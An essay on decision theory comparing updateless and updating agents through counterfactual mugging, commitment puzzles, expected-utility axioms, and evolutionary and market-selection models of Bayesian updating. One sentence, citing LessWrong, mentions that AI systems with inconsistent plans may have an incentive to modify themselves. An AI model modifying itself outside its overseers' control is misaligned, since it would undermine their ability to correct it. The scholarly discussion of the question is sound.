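The difference matters in an example on LessWrong's page. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the coin lands heads, and a UDT1 agent gives probability q to its choosing $20 on tails, whatever it chooses now. Taking $20 is worth 20q and taking $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so it takes $10 if q is below 1/3. If it has the same doubt about its choice on heads, it also takes $10 on tails. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible mappings from coin result to choice and takes $20 either way.

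Neither version specifies M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Dai considers it an open problem how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as what a predictor's program will output. An agent can use the definitions to choose once it knows how probable each history is under each policy, but they don't include a way to find those probabilities.

### The case for paying

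Before the toss, Ada would want to be someone who pays. According to LessWrong's page, an evidential decision theorist would agree to pay if asked at any time before learning how the coin had landed. A causal theorist would agree only if asked before the predictor had examined her, since agreeing later couldn't affect the prediction. Once they know that the coin landed tails, both refuse. The page compares them to people who would wait an extra week for $200 instead of $100 when both payments are a year away, but prefer the $100 when it is close. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the impatient people have changed how they value the two payments, whereas Ada has only learned how a coin landed.

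Her change of mind is still awkward for anyone who defends conditionalization as a way of keeping to one's plans. In the setting that Weinstein (2012) studies, dynamic consistency is equivalent to the absence of Dutch books, and Bayesian updating provides both. In counterfactual mugging, however, choosing by the updated probabilities breaks the plan, so consistency is not a reason to choose that way.

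An agent that expects to break its plans also has a reason to restrain itself in advance. If an updating Ada heard about the game in time, she would spend up to $4,950 on a contract that guaranteed she would pay. An updateless Ada would spend nothing on it. Meacham, borrowing a term from Skyrms, calls a decision rule self-recommending if the strategies it produces are among those it ranks highest. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory is always self-recommending, even for agents who are sure that they will conditionalize, keep the same values and follow the rule. Meacham counts this as a prima facie reason to look for another rule. UDT1.1 is self-recommending by construction, as long as the agent evaluates strategies by its prior. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any rule that always follows the best strategy by some standard will recommend itself by that standard.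 LessWrong's page adds that AI systems with inconsistent plans may have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky.

Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, uses a case from Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who can read your intentions will take you to the city only if you will pay on arrival. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would willingly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he failed to pay. He then wonders why one shouldn't just pay without the bomb.

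Updateless agents can also avoid some of the harm that free evidence does to agents who update on it. Suppose the predictor lets Ada authorize the payment before she hears how the coin landed. If she is an evidential theorist, she would authorize it and expect to gain $4,950. She would refuse if she heard the result first, so she expects that hearing it first would cost her $4,950. An updateless Ada would authorize the payment whether or not she had heard the result.

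Frank Arntzenius devised a similar case in 2008, which Meacham describes. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An evidential theorist then always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them gains $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet loses $1 rather than $2. The expected result over the series is a loss of $7. An updateless agent, even one that evaluates its policies by evidential standards, ignores the predictor and always bets on the Yankees, which gains $7 on average.

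More ordinary dealings can have the same structure. Arbital claims that updateless agents resist simple forms of blackmail and reject bad bargains in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Refusing a low offer loses money once the offer is made, but a proposer who foresees the refusal has a reason to offer more. This works only if the other side can tell how the agent would respond, as Bob could with Alice but Carl could not.

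A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging is an argument against causal decision theory more than against updating. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks Ada for $100. It then pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. If she always pays, she ends up with $9,900 whatever happens, and if she always refuses, she gets nothing. This avoids the objection that the gain exists only in a world that didn't come about. But an evidential theorist can conditionalize on the result and still pay, because paying on tails is good evidence that she would have paid on heads. A causal theorist refuses, because handing over the $100 now does not affect what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

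### The case for refusing

One commenter on Nesov's post suggests imagining that the predictor is about to say that the coin landed heads, and that you would have received $10,000 if you had been willing to pay on tails. You would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. The commenter concludes that if you want to be that sort of person, you had better pay when the coin lands tails. Another reader answers that the coin has already landed tails, so paying now can't raise the chance of getting $10,000.

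*Another attempt to explain UDT* defends paying by assuming that the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and that the two have equal weight. Learning that the coin landed tails changes nothing, "because the theory is 'updateless'". But Ada is asking whether the weights should stay equal after the toss. DiGiovanni makes the same objection to an agent who claims to be choosing a policy instead of an act. The policy of paying maximizes money only from the perspective of the prior, so appealing to the policy begs the question in favour of updatelessness.

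The argument that updateless agents end up richer runs into a similar problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it to support functional decision theory, a relative of UDT on which an agent considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Almost everyone who takes only the first box leaves with a million dollars, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. He thinks taking both is still rational, since you are then certain to get $1,000 more than you would by taking only the first. He describes Yudkowsky and Soares as measuring rationality by how well a pattern of behaviour serves the agent.

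Each side can point to people who did better, because the two sides compare different groups, and choosing a group already commits one to an answer about updating. Among everyone who faces the transparent boxes, those who take one box do better on average, but among those who can see a million dollars in front of them, those who take both boxes do better. Similarly, payers are richer on average among everyone who plays Nesov's game, but refusers are $100 richer among those whom the predictor asks for money.

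DiGiovanni also rejects the step from wanting a commitment to acting as if one had made it. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and ordinary decision theory can explain why. But forming an intention does not bind the later self, any more than declaring support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. In reply to Carlsmith, he imagines that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She is glad you were rescued, but burning the money now would achieve nothing. DiGiovanni thinks that your later self is in the same position as your mother.

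The comparison depends on treating your later self as a different decision-maker. It also leaves out that the driver relied on a prediction about you, not about your mother. DiGiovanni could reply that the prediction is over by the time anyone has to pay. He concedes that it might be reasonable to persuade yourself of updatelessness in advance, but he denies that this helps where no earlier self could have wanted the commitment. He points out that nobody was around before learning whether they would exist.

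Other philosophers may be sympathetic to his view. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz reports that most don't seem to believe in norms that directly connect past beliefs with present ones, which gives them a reason to deny that Ada has any obligation to the plan.

Another reader of Nesov's post raised a different objection by inventing a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose Ada will meet one of the two, and her prior probability of meeting No-mega is p. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so she should pay only if p is below about 0.33. An updating agent that has met Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent can't, because it still chooses using its prior, which includes the possibility of meeting No-mega.

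Defenders replied that it is just as easy to invent a third predictor who punishes what No-mega rewards, and that Ada has no reason to think either more likely. If so, the effects of these two predictors cancel out and she should pay. But then whether she should pay depends on her prior about beings she has never met, and if she had different expectations she should refuse.

Other commenters raised the stakes. In one version, the predictor would have revealed how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and it asks Ada to murder fifteen people if the coin lands tails. Someone replied that she should then think it more likely that she had gone insane. This is sensible, but it leaves open what she should do if she is sure of her sanity. An agent that always follows its prior could have to do something terrible for a benefit that it knows nobody will receive.

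### Binding

Decision theorists were arguing about commitments before anyone proposed UDT. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. She may eat any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. Suppose Eve is sure that no choice she makes will influence a later one. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking the present one, so she takes them all. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10, so Eve ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

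Arntzenius and colleagues deny that Eve was irrational. She could plan to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offered the next one she would have a compelling reason to take it. They compare her to a series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. No adviser can influence the others, so each correctly recommends taking the piece. Arntzenius and colleagues think rationality applies to individual decisions, with no further norms for whole sequences. In their view, people in Eve's position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

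The same defence is available to an Ada who refuses to pay, since she had no chance to bind herself before the toss.

Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle and distinguishes two meanings of binding. Agents might have an extra option, such as a contract, that takes them directly to the outcome of some strategy. Or they might have the willpower to carry out whatever they plan. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean the extra option, because willpower alone wouldn't help an agent that follows standard decision theory. If Eve planned to refuse the next piece and kept to the plan, she would no longer be following the standard theory. An updateless agent follows a theory that requires it to keep to such plans.

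The principle can excuse an evidential theorist's loss but not a causal theorist's, a consequence that its proposers, who are causal decision theorists, would hardly welcome. In the baseball case, an evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before the predictor spoke, so the principle excuses her loss. Now take a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acted before the agent was born. Nothing a causal theorist does can influence the prediction, so even if she can bind herself, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The principle does not excuse that result. Meacham rejects the principle and thinks it is open to objections similar to those against an earlier principle about mixed acts, which leave the choice to a random device.

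UDT doesn't entirely solve Eve's problem either. McAllister's definition assumes that some mapping has the highest expected utility, but for every finite number of pieces, a larger finite number is better. An updateless Eve would have to settle for a policy that was good enough. She would then have an advantage over the standard Eve, because she would keep to that policy.

### What happens to expected utility

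UDT ranks policies by expected utility, but an updateless agent can't use one of the main arguments for doing so. The argument concerns an axiom called independence. If an agent prefers prize L to prize M, the axiom requires it to prefer a gamble that yields L on heads and N on tails to the same gamble with M in place of L. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy this axiom and a few others chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

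A familiar defence of independence is that a trader could exploit anyone who violates it. Suppose an agent prefers L to M, but prefers a gamble that gives M on heads and N on tails to one that gives L on heads and N on tails. It owns the gamble with L and pays a cent to exchange it for the one with M. If the coin lands heads, N is no longer possible, so the agent compares L and M directly and pays another cent to get L back. If the coin lands tails, it gets N. Either way, it ends up with what it would have had without trading, but with less money.

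The second trade assumes consequentialism in the decision theorists' sense, which means that once N is impossible, the agent ranks L and M as if N had never been part of the gamble. An updateless agent instead keeps M when the coin lands heads, because it wanted M on heads as part of a gamble that offered N on tails. It pays the trader one cent and gets the gamble it preferred. Similarly, an updateless person with Allais preferences could choose A over B and D over C, and keep to both choices after learning that the number was 11 or less.

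Giving up consequentialism allows Ada to pay the predictor, but it also removes this reason for her to compare policies by their expected utility. The case for paying depends on that comparison, because the $4,950 is an expected value. An agent that chooses one policy for its whole existence faces a further difficulty, because coherence is a relation between several choices and this agent makes only one, so its choice has no others to conflict with.

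Paying does not itself violate the independence axiom. It can seem to, because Ada prefers keeping $100 to giving it away, yet before the toss she prefers the gamble in which she gives it away on tails. But the axiom applies only when both gambles have the same prize on heads, and here the prize is $10,000 in the gamble she prefers and nothing in the other.

A defender of UDT can therefore accept independence as a condition on a single choice between gambles. If two gambles offer the same prize on tails, it seems odd that this prize should affect which one is better. Many people find this reason persuasive without thinking about traders, though people with Allais preferences don't.

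In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai is more cautious about expected utility than many later accounts of his theory. He uses it to deal with mathematical uncertainty, but calls it "a temporary placeholder". His utility function applies to the histories of all the programs together. The agent can give each program a probability and a separate utility function only if its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. An agent whose preferences do depend on this could be updateless and still refuse to pay. For example, if Ada ranked policies by their worst outcome, she would compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and she would plan, before the coin was tossed, to refuse.

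## Evolutionary models in which updating is the fittest policy

Updateless choice alone does not determine how an agent should rank policies, so Ada can rank them by their worst outcomes. Natural selection also ranks policies, because those that lead to more offspring tend to become more common. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, Okasha finds that when an animal can respond to a signal about its surroundings, the policy that ranks highest under natural selection is the one a Bayesian would follow.

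### Snakes and leopards

The animal in Okasha's model forages in a place where it may meet a snake, a leopard or no predator. It can stay put and eat, climb a tree, or flee. The table shows how often each situation occurs and how many offspring each act yields in it.

| | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

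If the animal has no evidence, staying put is best. It yields 5 on average, compared with 3.83 for climbing and 3.67 for fleeing.

Now suppose the animal receives a signal, which is "unsafe" if a predator is present and "safe" otherwise, but does not distinguish snakes from leopards. Three acts and two signals give nine possible policies, of which Okasha compares three. An animal following Ignore stays put whatever the signal. An animal following Maximin chooses the act with the best guaranteed payoff. It stays put after "safe" and flees after "unsafe", when fleeing yields at least 1 and the other acts may yield nothing. An animal following Bayes chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given the signal. After "unsafe", the probability of a snake is 2/3 and that of a leopard 1/3, so the animal climbs, which has an expected payoff of 8/3, compared with 4/3 for fleeing and 0 for staying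 put.

The other six policies all start badly, by leaving a safe feeding ground:

| | Unsafe: stay put | Unsafe: climb | Unsafe: flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: stay put | 5 (Ignore) | 6.33 (Bayes) | 5.67 (Maximin) |
| Safe: climb | 2.5 | 3.83 | 3.17 |
| Safe: flee | 3 | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Suppose that 600 animals follow each policy, and that in each group 300 meet no predator, 200 meet a snake and 100 meet a leopard. The Bayes group leaves 3,800 offspring, the Maximin group 3,400 and the Ignore group 3,000. If offspring inherit their parents' policy, and Bayes and Maximin start out equally common, Bayes animals will outnumber Maximin animals by more than nine to one after twenty generations.

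The hundred Bayes animals that met a leopard left no offspring, though each would have left two if it had fled. The policy's fitness includes both these losses and the gains of the two hundred that climbed to escape a snake. This criterion is ex ante because it averages over everything that might happen to an animal that follows the policy.

Okasha proves the result for any finite number of states, signals and acts. The proof uses the same signal-by-signal comparison that showed when updating leads Ada to follow her best policy. The signals may be unreliable, as long as each occurs with a fixed frequency in each state.

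### Policies without beliefs

This closes the gap that Okasha found in Brown's and Maher's arguments. Every pairing of an updating rule with a choice rule produces some policy, and no policy does better than the Bayes policy. His proof also covers animals that have no credences to update. A reflex that sends an animal up the nearest tree after an unsafe signal, and otherwise leaves it where it is, carries out the Bayes policy perfectly. He treats the Brown and Maher result as a special case of his own, except that their prior is the agent's opinion and his is the real frequency of events.

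But different updating rules can lead to the same act, as they did with Ada's umbrella. An animal with credences will climb after an unsafe signal whenever its credence in a snake is above 0.4. One that jumped to certainty, or stopped at 1/2, would therefore leave as many offspring as one that conditionalized and reached 2/3. Selection can favor one of these rules over the others only if the animals face enough different decisions for the rules to lead to different acts.

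The result also depends on the environment. Nothing in Okasha's model responds to the animal's policy, so an animal that updates carries out the best policy, and selection therefore favours updating. If others respond to an animal's dispositions, the same criterion can favour a policy that an updating animal would abandon. Suppose Alice's losses to Bob were losses of offspring, and Bob could still recognize vengeful animals. Vengeful animals would lose 8 offspring on average and forgiving ones 50, so the vengeful policy would spread, even though taking revenge after a theft leaves an animal with fewer offspring than letting the thief go.

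This kind of evolutionary argument therefore supports the best policy, and supports updating only as a way of carrying out that policy. In the predator example, the updating animal and the updateless one both climb, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the updating one.

### Information as a resource

In 2010 the biologists John McNamara and Sasha Dall applied the Ramsey-Good theorem to animals in "Information is a fitness-enhancing resource". *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall 2018) restates their model, which replaces utility with reproductive value, a measure of what an act contributes to the animal's fitness. The proof is otherwise the same. For Okasha's animal, the signal is worth 6.33 − 5 = 1.33 offspring.

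The theorem compares only Bayes with Ignore, as Okasha points out. It leaves open whether another policy that uses the signal, such as Maximin, might be better still. It also assumes that the animal responds optimally to the signal. Pike, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *A general expression for the reproductive value of information*, report the earlier finding that the value of information can never be negative "given an animal behaves optimally". An animal that fled when the signal was "safe" and climbed when it was "unsafe" would average 4.33, and would be better off if it could not perceive the signal.

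Field and Bonsall also account for the energy and time it takes to gather information. They look for conditions under which information would have no value even if gathering it took neither. One is that only one observation is possible, for instance because no predators are about for the moment. Another is that the animal can't respond usefully to what it observes. In such periods, watching uses energy and time and gains the animal nothing. They suggest that this could help explain sleep, in which an animal is less responsive to its surroundings than it is at rest. Most explanations treat the resulting vulnerability as a side effect of some vital function of sleep. Field and Bonsall argue that an animal may do better to stop watching in dependably safe periods, though they don't deny that sleep also has vital functions.

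These conditions are narrower than they need to be, since information does net harm whenever getting it reduces fitness by more than using it adds. Suppose that snakes remain twice as common as leopards but predators become rarer overall. As long as the animal would stay put without the signal, the signal raises its expected number of offspring by 8/3 times the probability that a predator is present. If keeping watch lowers that number by 0.1, the animal benefits overall only when the probability is above 3.75 per cent.

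They also argue that even free information may not benefit an animal whose rules of thumb rest on typical experience, because after a typical observation the animal may expect a lower payoff than it did before. But information can lower an animal's expected payoff and still help it. In Okasha's example, an "unsafe" signal lowers the animal's expected payoff from 5 to 2.67, but without the signal the animal would have stayed put with a predator nearby and left no offspring.

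### From fitness to justification

Okasha moves from behaviour to beliefs by imagining an animal with separate internal representations of how probable and how desirable things are. It will follow the Bayes policy if its prior equals the true frequencies, its desires match how things affect its fitness, and it conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility. He thinks selection could plausibly supply the desires as well as the prior, since many animals are born with a taste for certain foods.

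However, selection can shape these states only through what the animal does. Suppose the animal wrongly believes that leopards are twice as common as snakes. After an unsafe signal its credence in a snake is 1/3, so it flees and averages 5.67. A more accurate prior would correct this choice, but so would a second error. If the animal also valued escaping from a leopard at 1 instead of 2, fleeing would seem to be worth 1 and climbing 4/3, so it would climb. Because errors can cancel in this way, well-adapted behaviour is weak evidence of an accurate prior, though the same two errors might not cancel in another decision.

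An animal that acts by reflex may have no prior at all. Okasha cites work by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues showing that simple rules of thumb can produce adaptive behaviour with far less computation than finding the optimum. He distinguishes sharply between an animal that follows such a rule, which is Bayesian only in an "as if" sense, and one whose internal states actually combine and change as Bayesian principles require. His model doesn't predict when evolution will produce each kind. He also finds it awkward for his argument that people are notoriously bad at working out conditional probabilities, and suggests that it may be a good thing that the argument is not conclusive.

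Even if conditionalizing evolved because it was adaptive, it might not be rational. If Ada doesn't want children, the fact that conditionalizing helped her ancestors have them gives her no reason to keep conditionalizing. She could replace offspring with her own utilities, and the algebra would still work. But if she also replaced the real frequencies with her own credences, her argument would be like Brown's, which needs no evolutionary history. The history could add some support for her prior.

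Those who favour the historical justification can reply that only it could support a prior without circularity. Bruno can defend his distrust of the forecasters only by calculations that use his own prior. Economists meet the same problem when they assume that traders have correct beliefs, or at least priors that do not exclude the truth. Blume and Easley (2008) argue in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that such a prior "cannot be derived from learning", because the model of learning already includes the prior. A record of success does not depend on the agent's opinions, since animals with badly mistaken priors left fewer descendants however much they expected to gain by following them.

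This explains why an inherited prior might be reliable, but Ada can't use it as easily as an argument for trusting hers. To conclude that what served her ancestors will serve her tomorrow, she has to assume that tomorrow will be like the past, and that assumption is part of her prior. Externalists hold that a reliable origin can justify a belief even if the believer can't show that the origin is reliable, so they can accept her ancestors' record as justification. Someone who thinks a justification must be available to the agent will find the argument circular.

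A prior's track record also supports it only relative to the priors it competed with. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm's success likewise depends on being better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

### Traders who update

Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition would drive out firms that did not behave as if they maximized profits. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) trace how Paul Cootner and others extended the idea in the 1960s to investors. On this view, traders with better forecasts gain wealth from the others and so have more influence on prices. Wealth plays the role that offspring play in biological evolution, although Blume and Easley warn elsewhere against taking the comparison too far, since markets have nothing that corresponds to genes.

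Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, use a simple model of such a market. For each possible state there is an asset that pays 1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Every day the traders divide all their wealth among these assets. Suppose a trader with a share *w* of total wealth puts a fraction α_s of it into the asset for state *s*, which has a price of p_s. If *s* occurs, the trader's new share is

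w × α_s / p_s.

The price p_s is the average of the traders' fractions, weighted by their wealth. Traders who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run set each fraction equal to their probability for the state. The formula then has exactly the form of conditionalization. Shares of wealth correspond to prior probabilities, and traders correspond to hypotheses, which gain or lose weight according to how probable they made the outcome.

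Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 each day. Ada knows this, while Bruno always believes it is 0.5. A wet day multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If it rains on 400 days out of a thousand, the ratio grows by a factor of more than 500 million. Bruno's share of the wealth tends to zero, so economists say that he vanishes and Ada survives.

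A third bettor, Clara, starts with a credence of 1/2 that the chance is 0.4 and 1/2 that it is 0.5, and conditionalizes on the weather every day. Her wealth is always what it would have been if she had given half her money to a manager who bets like Ada and half to one who bets like Bruno, and never moved any of it between them. The ratio of the first fund to the second always equals the ratio of her credence in 0.4 to her credence in 0.5. Since the first fund keeps pace with Ada, Clara's wealth relative to Ada's can never fall below half its initial level, and she survives. Her daily updating therefore carries out a plan that she could have made before the first day and never revised.

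Clara survives because she updates and because her prior is good. Dora starts with a uniform prior over every chance of rain between 0 and 1. She also conditionalizes perfectly, and her estimate approaches 0.4, but she loses money while she learns. After 1,000 days with rain on 40% of them, her wealth relative to Ada's is about 1/26 of its initial level, and after 100,000 days it is about 1/258. So Dora vanishes, even though her prior did not exclude the truth. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, other things being equal, markets select for Bayesians whose priors include the truth and, among these, for those who consider a smaller range of possibilities.

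Easley and colleagues compare Bayesians with no-regret learners, algorithms from computer science that assume nothing about how the states come about. Regret is how far a learner's total growth in log wealth falls short of what the best fixed division of wealth would have achieved in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per day shrinks towards zero. They prove that a trader survives only if its regret relative to every competitor stays below some constant. Even the best algorithms' regret grows with the logarithm of time, as Dora's does, which is very slow but still enough to make them vanish in competition with someone like Clara.

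The same algorithms drive out Bayesians who make small mistakes. If none of the models a Bayesian considers is correct, its regret grows in proportion to time, however close the nearest model is. Suppose Bruno improves and becomes certain that the chance of rain is 0.39. If he and Dora start with equal wealth and it rains as often as usual, she will still overtake him, but it will take about 23,000 days, or 63 years. A Bayesian who considers the right models can also be driven out if it makes small random errors in how it weighs its prior against new data. Even errors that average out to zero stop it from settling on the truth. Easley and colleagues call Bayesian learning fragile for these reasons.

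Their traders reinvest everything they have. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) lets traders choose how much to save, and finds that among those who discount the future at the same rate, the ones who predict accurately prosper and the others lose out. Blume and Easley generalize this to complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every possible state. There, survival depends only on traders' beliefs and how heavily they discount the future, not on their attitudes to risk. A trader with false beliefs eventually gives up nearly everything in the futures that seem impossible to them, including the one that occurs.

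In incomplete markets, traders with correct beliefs can vanish. If optimists drive up the price of an asset, a trader who knows what it is worth may sensibly save less and consume more now, which suits her own preferences but shrinks her wealth. In their survey, Blume and Easley also report that rational investment rules can lose to rules that no rational trader would adopt, even when everyone saves at the same rate. These results suggest that survival is not a test of rationality in markets, just as it is not in biology.

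Market selection also differs from Okasha's model in what it maximizes. Suppose Ada is too small a trader to affect prices, and the assets for wet and dry days each cost 0.5. If she bet all her money on dry weather every day, her expected wealth would grow by 20 per cent a day, compared with 4 per cent if she put 40 per cent on wet and 60 per cent on dry. But the first wet day would ruin her and every other trader following the same policy. Okasha's animals meet their predators separately, so some survive when others with the same policy die.

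## Evolutionary models with risks shared by a whole population

A single drought or hard winter can harm every member of a lineage at once. When risks are shared in this way, selection no longer favours the policy with the most expected offspring. The best act after one signal can also depend on what relatives do after a different signal, which matters more for the dispute about updating.

### Why the growth rate decides

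In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) compares two ways of foraging. Suppose a safe forager always leaves 5 offspring, while a risky one leaves 9 if it meets no predators and 1 if it does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If each risky forager meets or escapes predators independently of the others, then in a large population about half of them leave 9 offspring and half leave 1. Their average is very close to 5, so the two types grow at almost the same rate.

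Now suppose that in each period predators are either present for everyone or absent for everyone. If they are present in five of ten periods, a risky line multiplies by 9⁵, or about 59,000, and a safe line by 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Both types have the same expected number of descendants, but over nine-tenths of the risky type's expected number comes from cases in which at least eight of the ten periods are free of predators, and the chance of that is only about 5 per cent.

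Heller and Nehama (2021) derive the long-run growth rate of a line in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*. The line's size after T generations is its initial size multiplied by T growth factors, so the logarithm of its size grows by the sum of their logarithms. If the growth factors are independent draws from the same distribution, the law of large numbers implies that the average of these logarithms approaches its expected value, which is the long-run growth rate. Exponentiating this rate gives a typical growth factor per generation, which is 5 for the safe foragers and √(9 × 1) = 3 for the risky ones.

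Most real risks are partly independent and partly shared. John McNamara in 1995 and Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, analysed the combination. Let ω be the state that all members of a population share, such as the weather, and let r(ω) be the average number of offspring that members of a type leave in that state. Selection favours the type with the highest value of

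Σ_ω P(ω) × ln r(ω).

Independent luck averages out inside r(ω), so the logarithm penalizes only the variation between shared states. If there is no shared risk, r has a single value, and this criterion ranks types by their expected offspring, as in the example of the snakes and leopards. (In a small population, independent luck doesn't average out completely, and it also carries a small penalty.)

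Robson concludes that the fittest type is less averse to independent risk than to shared risk, and that its choices can violate expected utility theory. Okasha reports an example of Robson's with two gambles. The first gives everyone 9 offspring or everyone 1, with equal chances. The second gives each individual a separate even chance of 8.5 or 1. An individual who cares only about its own offspring should take the first, which has the same chance of the bad outcome and a better good one. But selection favours the second, which has a growth factor of 4.75, compared with 3 for the first. No utility function defined on an individual's own offspring can reproduce this ranking, because the gambles differ mainly in whether relatives all have the same outcome.

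The result depends on how a shared risk affects the population. Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), use a continuous-time model that distinguishes environmental variations, which change birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which suddenly reduce the population. Evolutionarily optimal behaviour maximizes a utility with a separate term for each kind of risk, and the term for environmental variations is an ordinary expected utility. The penalty for shared risk is therefore easiest to see where a bad year kills many individuals at once.

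### Seeds that hedge their bets

In a simple example, a plant's seeds can germinate or stay dormant for a year, and wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives as one seed in either. If a share g of the seeds germinates, the lineage multiplies by 1 + 3g in a wet year and by 1 − g in a dry one. Its long-run growth factor per year is √((1 + 3g)(1 − g)).

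| Share that germinates | Wet year | Dry year | Mean | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.155 |
| Half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.118 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The product is greatest when g is 1/3. If all the seeds germinate, each has 1,024 expected descendants after ten years, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any. Biologists call the policy of germinating only some of the seeds bet-hedging.

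A seed can't partly germinate in the way that a trader can invest part of her money, so a lineage can spread its risk only if similar seeds behave differently. Chance events in each seed's development would be enough to cause this. Heller and Nehama explore another possibility for animals and people, which is that individuals inherit different attitudes to risk. In their example, everyone chooses between a safe option that yields 1 offspring and a risky one that yields either 4 or 0.25 for all who take it. If everyone chooses the same option, the growth factor is 1 whichever option it is, but if half of them take the risk, it is 1.25.

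An irrelevant mark can also divide the seeds. Suppose that one third of them carry a mark A and the rest a mark B, and that the marks have nothing to do with the weather. A policy now prescribes what to do for each mark. These are the growth factors of six policies:

| | No B-seeds germinate | Half the B-seeds germinate | All B-seeds germinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A-seeds germinate | 1.155 | 1 | 0 |
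| No A-seeds germinate | 1 | 1.155 | 1 |

The B-seeds should all stay dormant if the A-seeds germinate, but half of them should germinate if the A-seeds stay dormant. So the best act at B depends on what happens at A, even though a B-seed's chance of a wet year is 1/2 in either case and its own offspring depend only on the weather and its own act. Unlike the expected utility of Ada's policies, the growth rate doesn't split into one term per signal, because seeds with both marks contribute to the total inside the logarithm.

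The table has two best policies, and a lineage has to follow one of them consistently. If the A-seeds followed the policy in the top row and the B-seeds followed the one in the bottom row, two thirds of all seeds would germinate and the lineage wouldn't grow.

Seeds that conditionalized on their mark and then maximized expected offspring would all germinate, since they would expect 2 offspring from germinating and 1 from staying dormant, and the line would die out in the first dry year. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* suggests that a non-Bayesian updating rule could have a selective advantage when risk is shared, and the marked seeds are an example. A seed that maximizes expected offspring germinates only if its credence in a wet year is above 1/4. Suppose this credence stays at 1/2 after mark A but falls to 1/10 after mark B, as if B were evidence of drought. Then all the A-seeds germinate,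 none of the B-seeds do, and the line grows as fast as it can. The mistaken credence helps only because it offsets a choice rule that ignores the shared risk. With a better choice rule, the seeds could keep accurate credences.

### Choosing after a signal

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* (Sadowski and Sarver, draft of December 2024) develops a general theory of such cases. In its model, individuals inherit a plan that prescribes an act for each possible signal. In each generation, chance first determines a state ω for the whole population, then determines a private state s and a signal σ separately for each individual. In the paper's illustration, ω is how well a new vaccine works, s is how a particular patient responds to it, and σ is the result of that patient's laboratory tests.

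Write f(σ) for the act that the plan prescribes after σ, and n(f(σ), ω, s) for the number of offspring it yields. In a simplified form that leaves out random choice and some other features, the long-run growth rate is

V(f) = Σ_ω P(ω) × ln [ Σ_{s,σ} P(s, σ | ω) × n(f(σ), ω, s) ].

The first theorem states that a lineage whose plan maximizes V grows at least as fast as any other in the long run. The second concerns choice after a signal. Suppose that members of the lineage follow the plan f after every other signal, but do g after σ. Their growth rate is then

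V(g | σ, f) = Σ_ω P(ω) × ln [ P(σ | ω) × N(g | ω, σ) + R(ω) ],

where N(g | ω, σ) is the average number of offspring of those who receive σ and do g, and R(ω) is what relatives with other signals contribute. For the B-seeds, R(ω) is the contribution of the A-seeds. If the A-seeds germinate, R is 4/3 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, so any survivors of a dry year must come from the B-seeds.

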